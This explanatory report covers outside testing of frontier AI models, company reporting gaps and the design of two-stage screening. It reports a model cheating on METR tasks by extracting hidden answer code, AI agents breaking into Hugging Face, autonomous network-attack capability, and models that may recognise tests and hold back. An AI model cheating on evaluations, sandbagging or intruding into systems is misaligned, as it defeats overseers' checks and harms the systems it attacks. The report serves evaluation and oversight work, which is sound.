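# Third-party testing of frontier AI models: who tests, what is tested and how two-stage testing works

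## What is third-party testing of a frontier AI model?

Third-party testing of a frontier AI model is testing for serious dangers by someone other than the company that made it. Testers might check whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a computer network by itself, or hide its misbehaviour from the people running it. They work for government institutes, non-profits, universities and private firms. Some can use only the public product, while others see unreleased models and internal records on terms they agree with the company.

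A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The exact cutoff is a convention. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, whereas laws usually set a threshold of computing power used in training. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it bears more directly on risk. The practical advantage of computing power is that a company knows the figure before anyone tests the model. The developer is the company that trains the model, not a firm that only builds products on it.

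An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what others can stop it from doing. These can differ, as when a model knows how to culture a pathogen and refuses almost everyone who asks, but answers a user who disguises the question. Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing a capable model, such as refusals, filters and account checks. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Without it, testers can't easily tell whether a model failed a test because it lacks the ability or because they did not bring it out.

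Two kinds of company document come up often in third-party testing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, which includes the developer's own test results and sometimes those of outside testers.

### One test from start to finish

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on a new model from the developer Anthropic. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments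 of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute concluded from this that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help, once someone has got it into the network. It drew no firm conclusion about well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Performance was still climbing when the token budget ran out, so the model would probably have scored higher than three in ten with a larger one. The same model also failed a second simulation, which centred on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

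The AI Security Institute later ran both simulations on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would score three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The industrial result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that simulation before. A score applies to one version of a model under one set of conditions, but reusing the test allows rough comparisons between developers. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave the corporate attack to Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and TechInformed reports that the model succeeded once in ten attempts.

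A test is easy to score when success means taking over a network. Scoring was much harder when METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

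### Testing, reviewing, auditing and investigating

Outside testers often rely on the developer's own numbers, so it helps to know what kind of check one is reading about. The name of a check may not make this clear. Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably, although the activities may have different aims. Red-teaming alone can mean an open search for unforeseen harms, which calls for a broad range of testers, or a test of one particular safeguard, which may call for specialists.

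The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let outsiders assess their systems, their significant incidents and their practices. Each of these is a separate object of study, as are the developer's own test results.

Testing a model produces new facts about the model, as the network attack did, while reviewing the developer's tests produces a judgement about the developer's evidence. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger that AI might come to automate AI research. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had cited a survey of model use that METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and framing. Such a finding does not show that the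 model is dangerous, since a conclusion may be correct even if the argument for it is poor.

An audit is a check of a developer's claims, records and practices against a stated standard, which a test of raw ability does not need. It can cover things that no test of a model can, such as how well the company guards the model against theft or how its managers decide that a model is ready. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a combined examination of systems and practices that may include tests of the model. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, so someone who examines only one part can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the whole.

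An investigation starts after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how Greenblatt and two METR employees reconstructed what the agents had done. According to METR's summary, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, the three worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Such an investigation can uncover behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

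### What the outsiders contribute

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, names three functions that outside assessment serves for the developer. Its account leaves out audits and checks of legal compliance, and it describes what member companies do or have considered doing "where appropriate", so it is best read as the industry's view of its own arrangements.

In what it calls confirmation, outsiders take the developer's method as given and check whether the work is sound. They may rerun the tests, which can expose errors in how the company carried them out or show that a small change of wording alters the result. They may review the design, checking, for example, whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Or they may follow the whole argument from the test results to the claim that the model is safe.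 Each approach misses some problems. For example, a design review will not catch a bug in how a test was run, and rerunning a badly designed test will reproduce the same meaningless result.

Outsiders add robustness, in the forum's sense, by testing with methods they choose themselves. If they reach the same conclusion as the developer using different methods, that conclusion deserves more confidence. This function also covers adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would.

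Supplementation means providing the developer with expertise or extra staff, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the company's internal team. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as building custom assessments more than evaluating safety claims. It may well improve the company's testing, but it does not give the public an independent check. A company's statement that it "worked with outside experts" could refer to any of the three.

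In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research instead distinguishes mainly between generating facts and analysing evidence. He thinks the two need different skills and objects that writers on AI auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, conflate them. For example, a team that tries to break into a company's computers gains little from belonging to the organisation that judges the company's overall risk. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Brundage and colleagues allow for auditors who subcontract or form consortia, so one body can weigh all the evidence without having produced it.

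Shlegeris also asks whether readers can see the facts behind a conclusion. An assessor may study a company's confidential information and publish only the verdict, which he calls "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean the term as an accusation. This arrangement lets companies share more with assessors, but readers have to take more on trust. Assessors can also have secrets of their own. A third distinction is between the risk a developer poses now and its preparedness for later risks. Present risk is easier to establish, but it may stay trivial until shortly before it becomes severe. Any judgement of preparedness depends on contested assumptions about the future. Shlegeris classifies some existing and proposed projects as follows.

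| Project | Facts or analysis | Conclusion rests on company secrets | Conclusion rests on assessor's secrets | Present risk or preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities by METR and UK AISI | Facts | No | Yes | Present |
| Attempts to break into a developer's computers | Facts | Yes | No | Present |
| METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | Analysis | Yes | No | Present |
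| Ratings of companies' risk management by the non-profit SaferAI | Analysis | No | No | Preparedness |
| Audits as Brundage and colleagues propose them | Both | Yes | No | Both |

### When in a model's life testing can happen

Outsiders have most often tested a model shortly before release, when it is nearly final and the company can still delay the release or add safeguards. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol at this stage. However, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer has it. Staff may already be using it to write code, and someone could steal it.

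Testing before internal use would address this, but most outside assessments published so far have covered models that companies were already using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed such models at four developers. Testing could start even earlier, during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had promised to allow this but had named no partner and set no terms of access.

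After a model is released, testers no longer need the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations METR carried out without company involvement on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Testing after release also catches changes that developers make to their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes are so frequent that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

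### From 2023 to 2026

The earliest evaluation on METR's list dates from March 2023 and covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In mid-2023, Anthropic responded to a US government consultation with *Charting a path to AI accountability*, which called for outside auditors and mandatory external red-teaming of advanced models before release. This requirement would have applied to Anthropic too. The response added that good external testing had to exist first, because nearly all the people able to do it worked at private AI companies.

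In March 2024 Anthropic proposed a two-stage design, in which experts thoroughly test only the models flagged by a fast automated screen. That August the US government's testing institute, since renamed CAISI, signed its first agreements with developers. Both agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, were voluntary. In 2026 Illinois created the first legal requirement for outside audits of frontier developers.

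## Why is a company's own testing not thought to be enough?

Anthropic was already testing its own models when it published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* in March 2024. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to test for misuse and accidents and to release only models that passed. The proposal nevertheless calls such testing insufficient because it "relies on self-governance decisions made by single, private sector actors". Anthropic wanted broadly trusted tests that would apply to everyone developing frontier systems.

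Anthropic stood to gain from industry-wide tests, which would stop less careful rivals from undercutting it. The tests might also prevent an accident that would provoke harsh regulation, which the post gives as a reason to act early. Anthropic mainly sells closed models but wanted the tests to cover models that anyone can download as well, and it admitted that it was "not an impartial actor" on that point. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, meaning that a company bends the rules to its own advantage. But Anthropic would also bear the costs of testing, and people with no stake in the company make most of the same arguments, which vary in strength.

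### The arguments for an outside check

A developer that finds its model too dangerous to release loses revenue and may fall behind competitors. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early so that the launch can go ahead. They also point to groupthink, in which people in close teams, without any bad faith, keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. The conflict of interest is a reason to doubt a company's reassuring results and its judgement calls, such as how high a score must be before it counts as dangerous, but it makes a published result that hurts the company more believable. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which offers its own evaluation method as a remedy, therefore goes too far in arguing that companies "cannot credibly evaluate their own products", however sophisticated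 their work.

Using an outside tester does not remove the conflict of interest if the company sets the terms. Frontier companies still largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

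One argument for requiring the same check of every developer is that their practices differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest overall grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). Anthropic's grade partly reflected its transparency, so the index is better evidence that practices vary than of which models are dangerous. Brundage and colleagues argue that if only willing companies submit to checks, the responsible ones bear the burden while the public stays exposed to the least careful. This is a good argument for a common obligation, but it does not settle who should do the testing, since a law could also make every company run the same test on itself. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that a common test achieves nothing if it is easy but inaccurate, and favours rich companies if it is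 accurate but laborious.

Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards, even if these slowed AI development. In a survey by Fathom, 67 per cent had a positive impression of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license or register to assess AI developers. Fathom promotes IVOs, and few respondents can have seen one at work. The polls show that people want a check, but they don't show that any particular check would deserve their trust.

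Brundage and colleagues argue, more practically, that customers and insurers can't easily tell a careful developer from one that makes the same claims without doing the work, and that a credible audit would help them to. For that to work, some companies would have to fail the audit. It may also matter who carries it out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social impact, so tests that reassure Americans or Europeans may not reassure everyone else.

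Outsiders may also know things that the developer does not. Some questions about weapons are classified, and Anthropic concluded in its 2024 post that only certain governments could test for the relevant abilities. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the American testing group TRAINS draws on the Departments of Defense and Energy, among other agencies. There is some evidence that such testing helps. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. But they doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to carry out most of the auditing. A company can also fill many gaps in its knowledge by hiring specialists. The need for secret knowledge therefore strongly supports government testing in a few areas, but it gives only weak support to outside testing in general.

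The last argument is that no existing regulator covers frontier models, which Anthropic called "everything machines". A medical regulator can examine a diagnostic product and a financial regulator can examine a trading system, but neither is responsible for the underlying model, whose abilities and weaknesses carry over into both. Kalkar and colleagues reply that the need for an independent assessment depends on how people use the model. One model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may warrant an assessment. In some settings, existing sector rules are enough.

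Each side is right about a different kind of risk. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen poses that risk in any product, whereas unfair hiring arises from a particular use. Anthropic's position has moved toward this distinction. Its 2024 post listed election integrity and harmful discrimination alongside national security. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory third-party tests in only four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

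### What company reports leave out

There would be less need to give outsiders access if they could check a company's testing from its published reports. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examined how far the reports allow this. They used a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) had proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The standard lists what a reader needs to know, such as how many questions a test has, who graded the answers, how testers elicited the model's abilities and how well human experts do.

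Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

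Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. For any single test, however, the Gemini report fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23.

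Such details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. SecureBio had not yet published that recommendation when OpenAI's report came out, but readers still had no way to know that the easier format might be hiding an improvement. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

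All three researchers had helped to write the standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote their reports. The sample is small, but it probably makes the industry look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports and some companies had published nothing comparable. The study measures only what companies reported, and a company may have tested well but reported badly. Some omissions are easy to fix. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing an example question without any hazardous details, so the developers' own association accepts that this is feasible.

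A harsher criticism of the 2025 reports was that their results mostly did not support their conclusions. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. On three of the four biology tests it reported, o3 matched or beat human experts, but OpenAI did not explain why these results were below its danger threshold or what score would have crossed it. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of its two new models, was below its threshold for biological weapons, but did not make clear which results led to that judgment.

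Weak elicitation made the reassurance even harder to accept. On one set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, whereas it had scored 0.51 when METR tested it earlier, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Other researchers reran some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5 per cent to 100 per cent.

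These cases are hand-picked because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. Meta correctly concluded that the model it tested was not a serious cyber threat, but its test could not support that conclusion, and a reader of its report would not have known that.

System cards have since become longer and in some ways more candid. The one for Claude Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, and Anthropic publishes a separate risk report. In the card, Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about its judgement on biological weapons, and cites tests by METR whose results match its own assessment of automated AI research. It also raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low". OpenAI has replaced some tests on which its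 models already scored near the maximum, and its *GPT-5.6 August update* instead reports results on difficult conversations modelled on real use.

Companies also correct their cards in public. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) fixed two errors in the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had given the alignment risk as "low" where the body of the card said "very low", and another passage described a change in grading that Anthropic had not made in the runs it published. Any careful reader could have caught the first error, but probably only someone with the company's records could have caught the second. Longer cards do little about errors like the second. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists the materials that outsiders would need to check various safety claims. For one type of claim, the list includes the evaluation pipeline and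 the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. Developers almost never release either.

### How far the comparison with other industries holds

Supporters of outside testing often compare AI with older industries. Amodei would model regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, while *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* points to company accounts and drug approval. Past failures in these industries support the worry about companies assessing themselves. Brundage and colleagues recount that American drug makers could sell medicines without approval until after one containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. They also blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on regulators who let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

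Outside checks have failed too. The energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard both had outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues cite them as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. To address this, Anthropic's 2026 legislative proposal would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer and, as The Decoder reports in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

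These industries also leave much of the testing to the company. Drug makers usually run or pay for their own clinical trials, firms draw up their own accounts, and aircraft manufacturers fly their own prototypes. An outsider then checks the evidence against set rules and can withhold approval. So the comparison supports outside review with that power more clearly than it supports having outsiders repeat every test.

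The comparison with financial audits and drug trials is weakest on the rules themselves. Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue, and drug researchers can count deaths and recoveries. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Nobody knows how much a ten-point rise on a virology test adds to the chance of an attack. Even with better measurements, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political choice. *The Standards Metaphor* (2026), a law article, cautions that talk of "standards" for AI can obscure policy decisions.

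Some outside checks can start before the missing measures are developed. The United States required drug makers to show that their products were safe before it required them to show that the products worked. The second requirement followed the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961. Some useful checks also need no theory of risk. An outsider can establish whether a company ran the test it described, ran it on the model it released, and reported all the results.

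### Whether testing regimes shift the burden of proof

Some people who want a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, think evaluation regimes do more harm than good. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely this is. The critics argue that, with so much at stake and so little understood, a company should have to prove that its research will not end in catastrophe before it continues. Under an evaluation regime, the company may instead go ahead until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. Charities and public bodies are left to show this, and they cannot certify that a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute says that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe".

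The critics add that a test result achieves little unless a law requires someone to act on it, and that work on evaluations has drawn money and talent away from campaigning for such laws. The evaluations also give developers respectability. Evaluators who rely on a company for access have reason to avoid criticising it, and the public may take their silence about the risk of human extinction as a sign that it is not urgent.

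Some researchers share the campaigners' worry about legitimacy. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that evaluation frameworks and other safety techniques also serve AI companies as a means of legal influence. After early work with OpenAI and Anthropic, which METR described as informal pilots, it had to explain that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). California's 2026 law on IVOs carries a similar risk. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law creates an official designation for these bodies without requiring any developer to use one.

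The best reply is that evaluators did not move the burden of proof, because companies may already develop AI where no law restricts it, and others must persuade legislators to stop them. A law that made developers prove safety would still need people and methods to judge the proof. Legislators can pass such a law more easily if evaluators already exist, because they can make an existing practice compulsory instead of inventing one. Illinois has since made outside audits compulsory, so voluntary testing has not ruled out binding law. The critics could answer, though, that an audit requirement is far short of what they want.

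Who bears the burden of proof depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Amodei's June 2026 essay is ambiguous about this. Comparing models with aircraft, he writes that the authorities should block any model that does not meet high safety standards, so the developer would have to show that its model meets them. But his specific proposal would let the government block a model found to present unacceptable risks, so an inconclusive test would presumably allow release. The burden-of-proof objection applies to the specific proposal and to voluntary testing, but is much weaker against the aircraft-style standard.

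## How is two-stage testing supposed to work?

Two-stage testing uses a quick, cheap test to identify which models need a slow, expensive one. Doctors similarly offer a scan to everyone in an age group and a biopsy only to people whose scan looks suspicious. In March 2024 Anthropic proposed this approach for frontier models as one of six requirements for a robust testing regime.

The item is only three sentences long. A company first runs a very fast, automated set of tests on its own system. This screening covers many kinds of risk and should be "biased towards avoiding false negatives", which are results that wrongly clear a dangerous model on some point. If the screening finds a potential problem, a more thorough test follows, in which human experts would probably lead in drawing out what the model can do.

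Designers should make the screen easy to set off, because experts can correct a false alarm after losing some time, but nobody looks again at a dangerous model that the screen has cleared. For example, if experts would start to worry about a model that answered 80 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, the screen might flag any model that scored above 50 per cent.

### What the proposal leaves open

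Anthropic did not say who should run the in-depth stage, who should decide which screening results should trigger it, or who should check that the company ran the screen honestly. Elsewhere in the post, it called for trusted third parties who could administer tests and audit companies' own testing procedures, but it did not connect them with either stage.

Anthropic's list treats two-stage testing and a small set of legally required tests as separate items. A common reading combines them, so that the company screens its own model and an outsider carries out the in-depth test. The legally required tests would cover areas where companies have poor incentives to govern themselves and where the gain in public safety outweighs the burden. Anthropic wanted few of these tests because it thought a large set would be onerous and make regulatory capture more likely. It suggested that private firms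 might carry them out, much as accountants audit company books, and that government agencies might carry out a few.

The post never identifies these legally required tests as the second stage of the two-stage design. As written, a company could run both stages itself, or a law could require the screen and leave the in-depth test voluntary. The common reading is a sensible way to complete the design because the whole post argues for third-party testing, but it is an interpretation.

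Anthropic also wanted companies to begin with practice runs, sometimes under outside oversight, to establish whether the tests work, whether companies can feasibly run them and whether a third party can validate them. It wanted the tests to balance accuracy against ease of administration, and two-stage testing is one way to do that. Every developer would face the easy test, and only those whose models it flagged would face the laborious one, so a small company with a harmless model would spend little on testing.

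### The arithmetic of a screen followed by a test

Let s1 be the share of dangerous cases that the screen flags, and s2 the share of dangerous cases that the experts recognise when they test them. A dangerous case has to be caught twice, so the share that the whole process detects is

overall detection = s1 × s2.

If the errors of the two stages are independent, the share of dangerous models that both stages catch is the product of their detection rates. A screen that catches 95 per cent and experts who catch 90 per cent together catch 85.5 per cent. Independence here means that the experts do as well on the dangerous models the screen flags as they would on all dangerous models. Even without independence, the combination can't catch more than its weaker stage would alone, and adding a screen can't catch a danger the experts would have missed. The screen is there to save expert time. It also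 reduces false alarms somewhat, because a safe model is declared dangerous only if both stages wrongly flag it.

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose that 10 of 100 pairs of a model and a risk, such as one model and biological weapons, are dangerous. The screen detects 95 per cent of the dangerous pairs and raises a false alarm on 30 per cent of the safe ones, so on average it flags 9.5 dangerous pairs and 27 safe ones, or 36.5 in all. Of the flagged pairs, the experts detect 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the safe ones, so on average they catch 8.55 dangerous pairs and wrongly confirm 1.35 safe ones.

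The table compares this result with other versions of the example. The experts' error rates are the same throughout.

| Dangerous pairs out of 100 | Screen | In-depth tests | Dangerous pairs caught | Dangerous pairs missed | Safe pairs wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 100 | 9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 95% detection, 30% false alarms | 36.5 | 8.55 | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 99% detection, 60% false alarms | 63.9 | 8.91 | 1.09 | 2.7 |
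| 80 | None | 100 | 72 | 8 | 1 |
| 80 | 95% detection, 30% false alarms | 82 | 68.4 | 11.6 | 0.3 |

When there are 10 dangerous pairs, the original screen saves almost two-thirds of the expert work and misses 0.45 more dangerous pairs than experts working alone would. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, at least for less than catastrophic harms.

Making the screen more cautious, so that it detects 99 per cent of dangerous pairs but has a 60 per cent false alarm rate, would require 27.4 more in-depth tests and catch 0.36 more dangerous pairs. That is about 76 extra tests for each extra catch, which may still be worthwhile if the danger is a pandemic. But keeping the original screen and improving the experts' detection from 90 to 95 per cent would catch 9.03 dangerous pairs in total, more than the cautious screen would, with no additional in-depth tests. A regulator with money to spend should therefore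 consider reducing false negatives in the experts' tests as well as in the screen.

When 80 of the 100 pairs are dangerous, the same screen spares the experts only 18 tests. Passing it is also much less reassuring, because 4 of the 18 pairs it clears are dangerous, or 22 per cent. In the original case, only 0.5 of the 63.5 cleared pairs were dangerous, or less than 1 per cent.

A screen's detection rate is hard to establish because its designers need known dangerous cases to test it on. If a screen flagged 10 out of 10 such cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74 per cent. A screen would have to flag 59 out of 59 to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it catches at least 95 per cent of dangerous cases. Practice runs on a few frontier models could not supply that many independent examples. Developers might create test cases by deliberately training models in dangerous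 skills, but a screen that catches those models might not catch one that acquired the same skills another way.

### How the design can fail

A fast automated test may elicit little of what a model can do. A low threshold for flagging doesn't help if the model refuses to answer, because it will then score near zero. If weak elicitation cut the screen's detection in the original example from 95 to 50 per cent, the whole process would catch 4.5 of the 10 dangerous pairs. The company wouldn't notice the problem, because it would see only a slightly shorter list of flags.

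Companies have used weak elicitation even in slower tests. After reviewing its first year under its safety framework, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities to be low, but it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. If three months was too short for good elicitation, elicitation in a very fast screen will probably be worse.

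One remedy is to screen a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. Another is for outsiders to run the in-depth test on a random sample of the pairs that the screen cleared. With the weakened screen, 68 pairs would pass, including 5 dangerous ones. Outsiders who tested 7 of the 68 at random would have about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one danger, rising to about 78 per cent over three such rounds. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to discover that a screen is bad, though they would probably miss any particular dangerous model.

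Random checks work only if the experts can detect what the screen missed. Both stages may fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back, or because nobody has thought of a particular route to a weapon. Overlapping misses raise the combined detection rate if each stage's own rate stays the same. A 95 per cent screen followed by 90 per cent experts detects 85.5 per cent of dangers if their misses are independent, but 90 per cent if the experts' misses include all of the screen's. However, a shared weakness can also make both stages' rates far lower than anyone believes, and agreement between the stages then looks like confirmation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic thinks.

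When the two stages share false alarms, the experts wrongly confirm more safe pairs. In the original example, they wrongly confirm 4.5 pairs instead of 1.35 if every safe pair that fools them also fools the screen, because the screen then filters out none of their errors. The remedy for both kinds of shared error is to make the stages differ in method as well as thoroughness. Experts who only ask more questions of the same type tend to repeat the screen's mistakes, so they would do better to look at evidence that the screen leaves out, such as the model's internal workings or its behaviour in real use.

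A screen also loses its purpose when it flags nearly every model, which may already be happening at the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a simple checkpoint for its two thresholds on automated AI research, the lower of which was the ability to fully replace an entry-level researcher. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would consider both thresholds ruled out. This was a sound screen while models failed it, but by mid-2026 even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Although the two measures differ, a checkpoint at two to eight hours can hardly distinguish between today's leading models.

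After a model passes such a checkpoint, testers still face the harder question of whether it is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The designers of a screen could raise the alarm level so that it flagged fewer models, but only if they knew where the danger began, which testers have to find out in the in-depth stage. It is safer to give every frontier model the in-depth test by default and to keep the screen for models some way behind the frontier.

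Finally, the developer may control the screen. A company that wants to launch on time can, without lying, choose narrow tests, screen an early version of the model, or rerun the screen after a bad result. Suppose that a screen detects 95 per cent of dangerous models per run, that its errors are independent between runs, and that the company runs it three times and accepts the best result. A dangerous model then fails the screen only if all three runs flag it, so the detection rate falls to 86 per cent.

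An outsider can catch this from the company's records if the company sets the tests and the alarm level in advance and logs every run. Outsiders working inside the company are well placed to do so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These assessments are much broader than a check of a screen, but similar arrangements could include one.

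Checking the records does not settle disputes about where the alarm level should be, or whether a model has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then. An early warning is meant to come while risk is still low, so the two judgements are compatible. If outsiders with good access can doubt whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company should not be the only one to decide. A government or standards body could set the level, or an outside reviewer could have the right to order an in-depth test.

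### The staged checks that Anthropic used and dropped

Anthropic put something close to its proposal into its own safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The October 2024 version included a preliminary assessment followed by a comprehensive one, and the May 2025 version kept both. The first version, from 2023, instead specified its evaluations in advance and required them every three months.

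The preliminary assessment was meant to establish whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, rather than to test for danger directly. A model met Anthropic's definition if it satisfied either of two criteria. The first was an improvement on automated tests in risky domains as large as a fourfold increase in computing power for training would normally bring. The second was six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation, which Anthropic measured by the calendar because it had no better measure. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment of a model that met neither criterion. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

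Measuring change doesn't require knowing exactly where danger begins, unlike trying to spot danger with a quick test. A company cannot avoid a full test through a series of small upgrades, because each model is compared with the last fully tested one. The six-month rule also covers old models, which can become more dangerous as people learn to use them better.

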